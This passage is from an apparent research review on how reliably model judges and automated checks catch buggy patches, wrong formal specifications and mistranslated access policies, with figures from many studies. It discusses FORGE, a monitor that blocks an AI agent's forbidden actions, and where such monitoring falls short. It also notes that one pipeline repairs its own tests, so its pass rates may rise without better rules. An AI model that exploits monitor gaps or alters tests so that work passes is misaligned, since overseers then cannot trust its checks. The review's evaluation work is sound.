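Generators routinely write comments that say what their code does, and a wrong comment can unintentionally mislead a judge. Removing comments before the review is an easy precaution. It also removes useful information when the comments are accurate, but in the 2025 tests by Jiang and colleagues it lowered the judges' average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

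### From short programs to real changes

Planted bugs are easier to find than many real ones. Mahmud tested 12 judges on 42 hardware designs, using both real mistakes by code-writing models and bugs planted by changing a single operator or value. The judges missed the real bugs in 28 of 504 checks and the planted ones in 9 of 504. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. It accepted 2% to 11% of Jin and Chen's buggy programs when it gave only a verdict, but 37% of the wrong Python programs that people had submitted to contests. The prompts and problems also differed, so bug type may not explain the whole gap.

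The short exercises also come from public benchmarks, so their solutions may appear in the judges' training data. Their requirements usually fit in a paragraph, but in a large project, much of what a change must do depends on code elsewhere, and the change may be wrong because of something it leaves out.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported issues in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests, 76 of them because the patch left something out. One of those 76 patches was supposed to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. The patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False) and came with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1.

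The judges were deliberately chosen from smaller or older model families than GPT-5.4. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only the changed lines, it accepted all nine patches with omissions in a first set of 32 attempts. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faulty patches in that set. When given an organised summary of the requirements, the changes and what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance.

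In Farrag's study, the official test results helped the judges far more than the examples did. With the results, five of six judges caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly. But those tests also defined the right answers, so the judges only had to read the results correctly. When the team used checks that would be available in practice, including generated tests that failed before the patch, the judge caught 76% of the faulty patches and wrongly rejected 66% of the good ones. Most of the false rejections came from cases that the automatic checks had not settled.

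Stronger models still miss bugs when reviewing real pull requests. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes 1,800 review tasks from 100 code repositories, in which an agent can explore the project and run experiments. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named 80% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change and 64% of those found only afterwards. A second check would be most valuable for the latter group, because human reviewers had missed those bugs. To get credit, the agent had to name the bug in its top five comments, which is harder than answering NO, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a false acceptance rate of 1% on short programs.

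Security flaws are at least as hard to catch. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into large systems such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 33% and 78% of the vulnerabilities, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. The results also depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's security tool lowered the share found by 8 percentage points, mostly because of refusals, while Anthropic's raised it by 8 points at a higher cost.

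None of these figures includes false alarms, which can be hard to define on real projects. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole repositories for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. No model found more than 21% of those bugs, but a panel of model judges rated most of the agents' reports as real. The agents tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of the software that other programs use. Developers may not want even a correct report. Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most of an AI reviewer's comments.

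Judges can still help when the available test is narrow. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) examines patches for crashes in an operating system's kernel, its central program. Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause, for example by setting a variable to a valid value instead of reporting an error. These patches would pass a test that only checks whether the crash recurs. A model judge agreed with people's assessments of such patches about 90% of the time.

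In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges review patches from 35 coding-agent submissions for 250 real software issues. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents. A follow-up with eight versions of a different agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The calculation in the first section assumed that a judge's error rates stay the same as the generator improves, which was not true in these tests.

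Li measured the judges' error rates on patches from one version of an agent and used them to correct the scores of the next version. The correction increased the error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the rates measured on the older version didn't hold for the newer one. A team that upgrades its generator therefore needs to label some of the new model's patches and measure the judge's error rates again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

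## How well do model judges detect a formal specification that says the wrong thing?

A verifier cannot detect that a specification requires the wrong thing, so a person or a model has to compare the specification with the requirement. The simplest method is to show a model judge both texts and ask whether they match. *Verus-SpecGym* measured how often this works by comparing a judge's verdicts with the results of running the specifications on concrete cases.

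### Asking the judge directly

The benchmark's 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. A good specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects everything else. The cases it should accept come from the contests' official tests. Most of the cases it should reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs, so the wrong outputs came from real programs. For each case, the verifier first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the specification into an ordinary program and runs it. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should in 77% of tasks, but specifications that also rejected everything they should in only 58% of tasks.

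GPT-5.3-Codex then judged its own specifications. Its prompt contained the problem statement, a few of the official tests and the specification. These are the results for the 527 specifications that compiled:

| | Passed every test | Failed at least one test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications, a false acceptance rate of 25.7%, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed, or 7.7%. Its balanced accuracy was 83.3%. Its approval was informative, since 36% of all the specifications were faulty, compared with 13.6% of those it approved (49 of 359).

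The errors lean the opposite way from those in most of the studies of short programs, where judges rejected too much correct code and accepted few planted bugs. The faults here were the generator's own mistakes, which are probably harder to spot than planted bugs. The generator and the judge were also the same model, so a misreading that produced a faulty specification could lead the judge to approve it. *Verus-SpecGym* tried no other judge, so its results don't show how much this mattered. The model doesn't seem to have failed mainly because it misunderstood the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that had only one right output for each input and for which it had written a faulty specification.

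The tests are finite, so they may have missed faults in some of the 310 specifications in the top left of the table. If so, more than 13.6% of the approvals were wrong. Some of the 26 apparent false rejections may also have been correct.

Judges do a similar task in formal mathematics, where a model translates a textbook theorem into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The translated statement can have a valid proof and still differ from the textbook's. In *ProofPatch* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B judged 1,487 translated statements with known labels and caught 87% of the faulty ones. Its rejections were right 90.5% of the time on textbook exercises but only 51% of the time (40 of 78) on graduate-level statements. The graduate-level statements came from *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which points out that how likely a rejection is to be right depends on how often the system under review makes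 mistakes. The harder mathematics may also have made the judge less accurate.

*ProofPatch* also searched mechanically for faults, for example by testing statements on random inputs or checking for contradictory assumptions. This flagged 47 statements. All but two were also labelled faulty, and those two are false when n = 0, so their labels were probably wrong. But the search found at most 8% of the faulty statements, even when it counted weaker signs such as an unnecessary assumption. The rest were mostly true and consistent statements about the wrong thing, which could be found only by comparing them with the original text. The judge had already caught most of what the search found, and adding the search results to its prompt did not improve its accuracy.

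Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had a coding agent translate a textbook on differential equations into Lean and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the results. The judge caught the agent proving seven separate theorems, for matrices of sizes 1 to 7, in place of a textbook theorem about matrices of any size. Other translations added assumptions or covered only part of a definition. When two of the researchers graded 20 statements, they agreed with all ten of the judge's approvals and eight of its ten rejections. The other two rejections came from the judge's unfamiliarity with conventions in Lean's mathematical library. Ten correct approvals are encouraging but don't prove much, since a judge whose approvals were wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten right in a row about 6% of the time.

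Agreement on totals is weaker evidence because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out. In *ReForm* (2025), a different work from *Re:Form*, a judge passed 87.7% of one set of translated statements and 65.6% of another, while human reviewers passed 86.1% and 69.4%. *ReForm* reports an error rate of about 14% on individual statements.

### Describing the specification without seeing the requirement

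A judge that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting, and may overlook that it never requires the output to contain the same items. Amster and colleagues built their tool, claimcheck, to avoid this by splitting the work between two models:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives the specification and any definitions needed to read it, but not the requirement. It writes a plain-English account of what the specification guarantees. This is called back-translation.
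2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the requirement and the plain-English account, but not the specification. It decides whether the two texts express the same guarantee and names any difference.

They ran it on the specification, described earlier, that removes the wrong end of an array. Haiku wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one". Sonnet compared this with a requirement to remove the front element and rejected the specification. The fault is obvious in Haiku's description, but in the specification it is a small difference in an index.

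Haiku's prompt also includes instructions to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. Sonnet's prompt lists harmless rewrites in the relevant language and typical mismatches, such as a wrong number or a missing condition.

### Testing for meaning instead of edits

To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of these, 362 are specifications of small Dafny programs. The rest are math competition problems written in Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) or Rocq (656), which are languages for machine-checked proofs.

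Benchmarks like this usually create faulty examples by introducing errors into correct ones. A program might return its inputs unchanged when the requirement is to swap them, or a theorem might have a different constant. Because only the faulty examples are edited, a judge could get a perfect score by noticing which statements look altered, without understanding any of them.

The benchmark therefore includes 1,029 controls, which are correct statements rewritten without changing their meaning. A control might merge two conditions into one with "and", or replace P with "not not P". In Dafny and Lean, the verifier proved each rewritten statement equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rewrites that preserve the meaning of any statement. The benchmark has 1,854 correct pairs, of which 825 are untouched. A judge that approved only untouched statements would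 catch every damaged one but approve only 44% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 100% without the controls and about 72% with them.

In an earlier version, the tool's prompts also gave a more direct clue because they included each example's name, and some names contained the word "control". The researchers removed this clue and discarded those results.

### Results by language

The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. The "list" is the same list of harmless rewrites and possible mismatches that the tool gives its judge.

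| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation, judge sees only English | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than direct judging across the four languages, but roughly 40% to 55% of that gain came from the list, which anyone can add to an ordinary prompt. Back-translation's advantage was 4.2 to 6.0 points over a direct judge that also had the list, which is the fairer comparison.

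Most of the tool's improvement over the direct judge with the list came from approving more correct statements. On Lean, the share of correct statements approved rose from about 70% to 87%, while the share of faulty statements caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. This meant about 105 fewer false rejections but about 50 more false acceptances. The tool also caught slightly fewer faulty statements in Isabelle and Rocq, by at most 3.3 points. It caught more only on Dafny, 94.5% instead of 92.3%.

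In the Lean result, back-translation is worse than the direct judge for a team that mainly fears approving a wrong specification. If 10% of a generator's Lean statements are faulty, then by the formula in the first section, the faulty share of approvals would be about 0.6% with the direct judge and 1.5% with back-translation. The team would, however, get far fewer false alarms with back-translation.

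A possible reason is that the Lean examples include subtle faults, such as a changed number or "less than" in place of "at most", which an English summary can hide. The Isabelle and Rocq sets contain no such changes, and 92% and 83% of their faulty statements, respectively, just negate the correct one, which is about the easiest fault to catch. The high scores on those sets mostly reflect how well a judge accepts harmless rewrites.

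### What each part of the method contributes

Amster and colleagues also ran the tool with the requirement shown to the first model. The share of faulty statements it caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while its approval of correct ones stayed the same or rose. Overall balanced accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. This pattern is consistent with the first model's description drifting toward what the specification ought to say. A model that has read "sort a list" might describe the faulty specification as "returns the list in sorted order". That description hides the fault because it suggests that all the items are still there, so the judge finds no mismatch.

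Showing the judge the specification alongside the English account also lowered balanced accuracy, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. In Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, the judge's approval rate for correct statements fell by 10 to 12 points. Because balanced accuracy fell by less than 5 points, the judge must also have caught a few more faulty statements. A team that can tolerate false alarms might therefore prefer this version despite its lower score.

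Removing the back-translation while leaving the rest of the judge's prompt unchanged lowered balanced accuracy by another 2.8 to 6.0 points. Because the list describes some of the rewrites used to make the controls, the researchers also checked whether it revealed the answers. Removing several of those rewrites from the list changed the results by less than a point.

### Stronger judges gain little

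The benefit of back-translation depends heavily on the judge. The researchers repeated the test with three other judges, using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. These are the balanced accuracies on Lean, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for comparison:

| Judge | Direct | Direct with the list | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
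| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |

DeepSeek, which ran with reasoning off, was barely better than chance until it received an English description of the specification. Gemini gained nothing over the direct prompt with the list, and the difference was also within a point in the other three languages.

Choosing a better judge helped more than changing the method. Gemini, asked directly and without the list, beat Sonnet with back-translation in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. With the list, Gemini beat Sonnet with back-translation in Dafny too. Back-translation might still help Gemini if it saw only the English account, but nobody has reported that test. This benchmark doesn't leave much room for improvement. Its statements are short, and a strong model can probably read them as easily as a summary. Back-translation may be more useful for long specifications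 that refer to many other definitions, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

### A test in which back-translation lost

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on problems from China's university entrance exam, and direct judging did better. Models had translated the problems into Lean, and people had labelled the translations as right or wrong. The comparison used DeepSeek-V3 for every role.

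| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision here is the share of approved statements that were correct, and recall is the share of correct statements that the method approved. The paper doesn't define these terms explicitly. These definitions match its use of "false positive" for a faulty statement that passed, though one of its other remarks fits the opposite reading. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

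The two methods made very different kinds of errors, which the F1 scores don't show. For every 100 correct statements in the test, the direct judge approved all 100, along with about 37 faulty ones. With back-translation, the judge approved only 50 of the correct statements, but only about 4 faulty ones. Back-translation did worse overall because the judge rejected half of the correct statements. A team that wanted to keep out faulty specifications, even if that meant rejecting many correct ones, would still have preferred it.

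Back-translation made the judge much stricter in *Mathesis* but mostly more lenient in the tests by Amster and colleagues. When asked directly, the *Mathesis* judge, DeepSeek-V3, approved every correct statement, so back-translation had no false rejections to remove. Sonnet, the judge in the other tests, rejected many harmless rewrites when asked directly. DeepSeek-V3's prompt, unlike Sonnet's, did not list differences to ignore, so a back-translation that left out a detail could have looked like a fault in the specification. *Mathesis* also used real mistakes by models instead of planted ones. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so any of them could explain the disagreement.

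LeanScorer, the best method in *Mathesis*, uses a model to split the problem into its conditions and conclusions. The model then compares each one with the Lean statement, without back-translation, and rates it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. One major inconsistency, such as "at most" where the problem requires "less than", leads to rejection, and several minor ones lower the score. *FormalRx* (2026) reimplemented LeanScorer and got comparable results.

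A judge that checks conditions one by one is less likely to overlook a missing one, but it can still miss a problem with the statement as a whole. Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer sometimes passed statements whose conclusion was just "True". These statements included all the right conditions but listed the intended conclusion as an assumption, so nothing remained to prove.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that combines the two ideas. It back-translates a condition in a program, then checks clause by clause whether the original text and the back-translation cover each other. The paper cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the original translation was right.

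### Letting a prover make the comparison

All of these methods leave the final comparison to a language model. If both sides are formal, a prover can compare them exactly. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this, using GPT-4 and Dafny on 60 small textbook programs. Each program came with an English description and a specification, and the system ran six checks on whether all three agreed.

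Two of the checks compare the description with the specification. In the first, a back-translation, GPT-4 describes the specification in English and then decides whether its description matches the original. In the second, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the English description, and Dafny tries to prove that it is equivalent to the existing one. The table shows how many examples each check rejected for the three kinds of faulty example in which the description and the specification disagree. With ten attempts, an example passed the check if any attempt succeeded.

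| What the researchers altered | GPT-4 compares English, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Dafny compares specifications, 1 attempt | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description | 70% | 57% | 95% | 90% |
| The specification | 40% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| The specification and the code | 70% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

Dafny's comparison caught far more faults than GPT-4's comparison of English descriptions. GPT-4 often overlooked information that appeared in only one description, unless the two directly contradicted each other. It approved all 60 correct examples, but this is weak evidence of reliability because it also approved many of the faulty ones. Repeated attempts weakened the English comparison further, because each one gave a faulty example another chance to pass.

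The prover's comparison rejected 15% of the correct examples on a single attempt, mainly because GPT-4 made Dafny syntax errors when it wrote the new specification. With all six checks together, the system approved none of the faulty examples and 75% of the correct ones, or 87% with ten attempts. The programs were very simple, and every description had to determine exactly one output for each input, which few real requirements do. GPT-4 was also a much weaker judge than current models.

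*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) also used a prover, but in a longer round trip, which it applied to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

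Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed before any repair, depending on the model and the area of law, and 79% to 86% passed afterward. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the share rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules. When GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own translations, it had attributed the errors to the first step almost every time, largely because it was instructed to examine that step first.

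Passing this check is limited evidence that a specification is correct, because Z3 compares the two specifications with each other and not with the original rule. For the faulty sorting specification, an accurate back-translation would be "the output is in increasing order", and an accurate translation of that sentence would give the same specification. Z3 would confirm that the two are equivalent, although both omit the requirement to keep the items. If back-translation and retranslation both worked perfectly, every specification would pass, however wrong it was. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can go undetected in this way, and they describe the check as necessary but not sufficient.

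The check can still be useful, because a rule that is hard to translate into formal language is likely to be hard to translate back. Before any repair, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and found the two unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed and 24% of those that failed. One of the researchers also read 25 formal rules without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were also fully faithful, so most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

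The repairs seem to have improved the pass rate much more than they improved the translations. Across both models and both areas of law, with each model diagnosing its own errors, the share of rules that passed rose from 57% to 83%, while the share with unrelated or contradictory texts fell only from 19% to 18%. The second measure is noisy because the small model often makes errors on legal language. But part of the gap arose because more than half of the diagnoses in Claude's runs attributed the error to the last step, so the repair rewrote the second formal version and left the specification unchanged.

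A check can reveal a condition missing from a specification only if it uses the original requirement. In claimcheck, the judge reads the requirement directly. One *Clover* check writes a new specification from the English description, and a prover compares the two specifications. The prover can find any difference between them, including one that a judge would overlook, but if both omit the same condition, it will find them equivalent and the error will go undetected.

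## How well can the translation of a written policy into executable rules be checked?

The formal specifications in the previous section mostly describe one function or one theorem. A written policy may cover everything that employees, customers or software try to do, and its intended readers can ask questions and use common sense. A program can do neither, so a translation has to settle what the policy leaves open.

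### What a policy leaves open

Policies often rely on terms they don't define. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online bookstore whose documentation lets publishers view their own books without explaining what makes a book theirs. The program's code records the publisher's username as the book's owner. A comment in the code adds an exception that lets a publisher called Dante also open one book that belongs to William. A translator that read only the documentation would miss the exception.

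The wording can also allow two readings. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in cars. One instruction applies when the agent switches on the air conditioning: "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%". The system's rule closes each window that is open more than 20%. The instruction could also mean that all the windows should close if any one of them is open more than 20%, and a rule written for that reading would also run.

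Clauses can conflict, as in the earlier example of managers and draft reports, and a policy may not state which one takes precedence. It may also lack a default for requests that no rule covers. In Rego, a widely used policy language, a set of rules without an explicit default returns "undefined" for such a request. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* warns that some software may then grant access.

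Policies leave some decisions to people. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules from several laws and standards and used a model to classify whether each one had an objective pass-or-fail test. By the model's classification, 86% of the rules from HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, had such a test, but only 33% of the rules from the selected articles of the EU's AI Act did.

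### Coverage and faithfulness

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions against a set of rules and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. FORGE is guaranteed to enforce its rules if every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. The guarantee covers only the rules as written, so somebody still has to check that those rules match the policy.

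Palumbo and colleagues divide this task into two duties. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one rule. Faithfulness means that the requirement behind each rule justifies it. One of their examples forbids sending information to an outsider if the message is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data. In Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases, the rule is:

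```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action *a* when all three conditions on the right are true. A translation without this rule would fail on coverage. A rule that left out `Tainted(a)` would cover the requirement but not be faithful to it, since it would block every external message with sensitive data. The faulty refund limit from earlier has the same problem, because it covers the requirement but limits the wrong amount.

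### FORGE's translation pipeline

Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, and they check the result in four steps:

1. The pipeline splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every rule carries the number of its requirement, which exposes requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
2. A model back-translates each rule into English without seeing the requirement, as in claimcheck, and the pipeline compares the description with the requirement.
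3. The pipeline uses recorded runs to check what the rules assume about the system, such as the names of data fields. A rule that refers to a field that doesn't exist never applies, and it produces no error message.
4. The agent works on sample tasks without enforcement. For each action that FORGE would have had to decide on, a model judge reads the policy and the conversation so far and gives its own verdict. The pipeline revises the rules until they agree with the judge on every recorded decision, apart from any on which a review finds the judge wrong.

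Palumbo and colleagues warn that agreement in the last step shows only that the rules are consistent with a model's reading of the policy. The same model translates and judges, so if it misreads a clause the same way both times, its judgment will agree with the translation.

They tested the pipeline on an airline's customer-service policy from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated service conversations. They ran it five times, using ten tasks to build the rules and three others to test them, with five attempts at each test task. These are the successful attempts:

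| Rules | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Translation 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Translation 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Translation 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Translation 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Written by hand | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

All five translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision, but their success rates ranged from 67% to 100%. Five more translations from an earlier version of the pipeline had also agreed with the judge on every decision, and the worst of them succeeded in 53% of attempts.

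Seven of the eight failures in the table were cancellations that the rules wrongly blocked. The airline's policy allows cancellation on several grounds, and the customer's reason matters only when the claim rests on travel insurance. The main mistake was to require an accepted reason for every cancellation. Checking the rules against the recorded decisions couldn't reveal this, because the judge had found all three attempted cancellations in violation, and even a rule that banned every cancellation would have matched those verdicts.

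The test tasks, by contrast, mainly measure whether the agent finishes the job, so they reveal rules that are too strict but can miss rules that are absent. For example, the airline's policy requires the agent to make only one tool call (a request to another program) at a time. The handwritten rules don't enforce this, yet they got full marks even though the agents in FORGE's main airline experiment made several calls at once in 34% of the turns in which they used tools. Comparing numbered requirements with rules, as in the pipeline's first step, is a better way to find such omissions.

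### How a misread clause passes every test

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system developed at Apple that translates access policies into Rego. A model first extracts the parts of each statement, such as the subject, action, resource and any condition. The system compares these parts with a list of the organisation's terms, and a model writes the rule. A linter (a program that looks for style problems and suspicious code) and a compiler then check the rule. Finally, the system generates a request that the rule should allow (a positive test) and one that it should refuse (a negative test).

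Suppose a policy lets the assigned nurse read a patient's chart, but the extraction step records the subject as "nurse" and drops "assigned". The result, slightly simplified, is:

```
default allow := false
allow if {
    input.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource == "chart"
}
```

The code compiles and passes the linter. The positive test confirms that a nurse can read a chart, and the negative test confirms that a receptionist can't. Both tests pass, although the rule lets every nurse read every patient's chart. Testing a request from a nurse who isn't assigned to the patient would reveal the mistake, but the test generator works from the same extracted parts, so nothing in its input calls for that test. *Structured Decomposition*, a later paper by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, lists this confusion of one person with a whole role among four common errors that compilers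 and syntax checks can't detect.

Prose2Policy accepted 389 statements and produced rules that compiled for 371 of them. Of these, 82.2% passed their positive tests and 98.9% passed their negative ones. The negative result is weaker evidence because the rules deny anything they don't explicitly allow, so a file with no working rule would pass every negative test. The positive result depends heavily on how the tests are written, and only 62.1% of the policies passed when fixed rules generated the positive tests instead of a model. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures mostly to the tests rather than the policies. They plan to have a separate model or a person help write the tests, so that the policy and its tests are less likely to contain the same error.

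Their later paper counts a translation as correct only if it compiles, satisfies the linter and passes both kinds of test. The full system translated 50.3% of 372 policies correctly, compared with 15.3% for a model given a single prompt. The single prompt got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, compared with 12.5% for the full system. A typical mistake was to refuse everything by default without writing the prohibition. Such a translation passes a negative test, but it stops blocking the action once another rule allows it. The full system also repairs its own tests, so some of its higher pass rate may come from changes to the tests instead of better rules.

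Mostofa and colleagues had a different model write the tests, using the same code, comments and documentation from 228 software projects. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the generated policies passed the official validators for their languages, but their decisions matched the expected ones in only 76% to 80% of tests for Rego and 82% to 87% for Cedar. The match rate was at least 98% for OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects. People who reviewed 390 of the tests judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, so bad tests probably explain only some of the mismatches for Rego and Cedar. Mostofa and colleagues also caution that a policy and its tests can share errors because both come from the same evidence.

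### Comparing each rule with its sentence

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes NGAC-IR, a system in which a language model fills in a form for each sentence of the written policy. The form records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then converts the forms into rules in a standard format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A grammar restricts the model's answers to the form, so every answer compiles. Without the grammar, 4.5% of answers failed to compile, but adding it had almost no effect on accuracy.

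To find misread sentences, NGAC-IR first runs five simple checks that don't use a model. One flags a sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" when the form records no permission or duty. Next, a fixed template turns each rule back into English, and a model judge decides whether the original sentence states that rule. A person reviews anything the checks or the judge flags.

The team tested this on 714 sentences from software requirements documents. They graded the outputs themselves, with help from a model and without knowing which system had produced each one. They found errors in 31 of NGAC-IR's outputs, so 95.7% were faithful. The checks sent 75 sentences to review, including 26 of the 31 with errors and another 24 with minor problems. Reviewers would read about a tenth of the sentences, and five errors would remain in the other 639.

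Comparing the rules with an existing reference translation would have been much less informative. Only 44.5% of the outputs matched it exactly, partly because of harmless differences such as "appointment_detail" versus "appointment_details".

Checks on the form of the rules also miss most changes in meaning. In one experiment, 120 rules gave broader access than the policy sentence allowed, such as access to a patient's whole record instead of the medical identifier. Structural tests from the team's earlier system caught 9.2% of these errors, while the judge caught 90.8% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. Across six kinds of inserted error, the judge caught 94.6%.

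Dropped conditions are harder for the judge to catch. NGAC-IR dropped the condition in four of the 714 sentences, and the checks missed three of these errors. The judge decides whether a sentence states a rule, and it may accept "students can register" as a fair account of "students can register until registration closes". The 94.6% doesn't reflect this weakness because none of the six kinds of inserted error was a dropped condition.

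The judge was the same model that had filled in the forms. With a judge from another model family, the checks found 24 errors instead of 26. With both judges, the checks missed four errors, only one fewer than with the first judge alone.

A condition that the model reads correctly can still be lost later, because NIST's reference software can't evaluate conditions. The standard version of the rules therefore grants 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) whether or not their conditions are met. The software still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because Habib and colleagues had worked out those answers from the compiled rules instead of the original sentences. They recommend a stricter version that leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for the application to check.

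### Laws and long standards

Laws and corporate standards are harder to translate than single sentences about access. Datla and colleagues applied their pipeline to parts of the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework for AI, HIPAA and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. A model extracts rules from each paragraph, including their conditions and exceptions. A judge looks for missing or conflicting parts, and another model call repairs the problems the judge finds. The pipeline can also use a solver to look for rules that require and forbid the same thing, but the solver will miss a misread clause that doesn't contradict another rule.

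Measured against rules that people had extracted, the pipeline's coverage was 55% for the AI Act and between 71% and 76% for the other documents. This measure is more lenient than the coverage that Palumbo and colleagues require, since a passage counts as covered if any rule refers to it, regardless of the rule's content. The content of the rules matched the human versions much less closely. The average similarity of their fields was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the rules "closely match" strong human baselines.

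Two human annotators did not fully agree either. They usually agreed on whether a passage contained a rule (κ = 0.83), but less often on whom the rule applied to (Krippendorff's α = 0.63). Some clauses may have no single correct translation to compare with.

With GPT-5-mini, adding the judge and repair step raised coverage from 93% to 94% and the similarity of the requirements to the human versions from 0.54 to 0.56. With GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 89% to 80% and similarity from 0.40 to 0.27. A weaker model may damage rules when it tries to repair them. The paper reports that coverage improved for both models, but its table shows an improvement only for GPT-5-mini.

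Removing duplicates can also remove requirements. With GPT-5-mini, this step lowered coverage from 94% to 89%. In an example from the AI Act, the pipeline merged two rules about using sensitive personal data to detect bias. One requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough, and the other requires their records to state why the sensitive data was necessary and why alternatives would not work. Datla and colleagues treat these as one obligation, but a provider could meet the first requirement without recording its reasons for using sensitive data.

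They also repeatedly found dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions and cross-references, and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". If an exception appears three articles after the paragraph being translated, a judge that sees only that paragraph can't detect that the rule omits it.

The team also added three rules extracted from HIPAA to an AI assistant. On 60 prompts, the share of responses that violated the rules fell from 34% to 5%. A model judge counted the violations by comparing the responses with the extracted rules, not with HIPAA itself. If the pipeline had extracted a rule incorrectly, the judge would have graded the assistant against the incorrect rule.

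### Proving the checker and reading the specification

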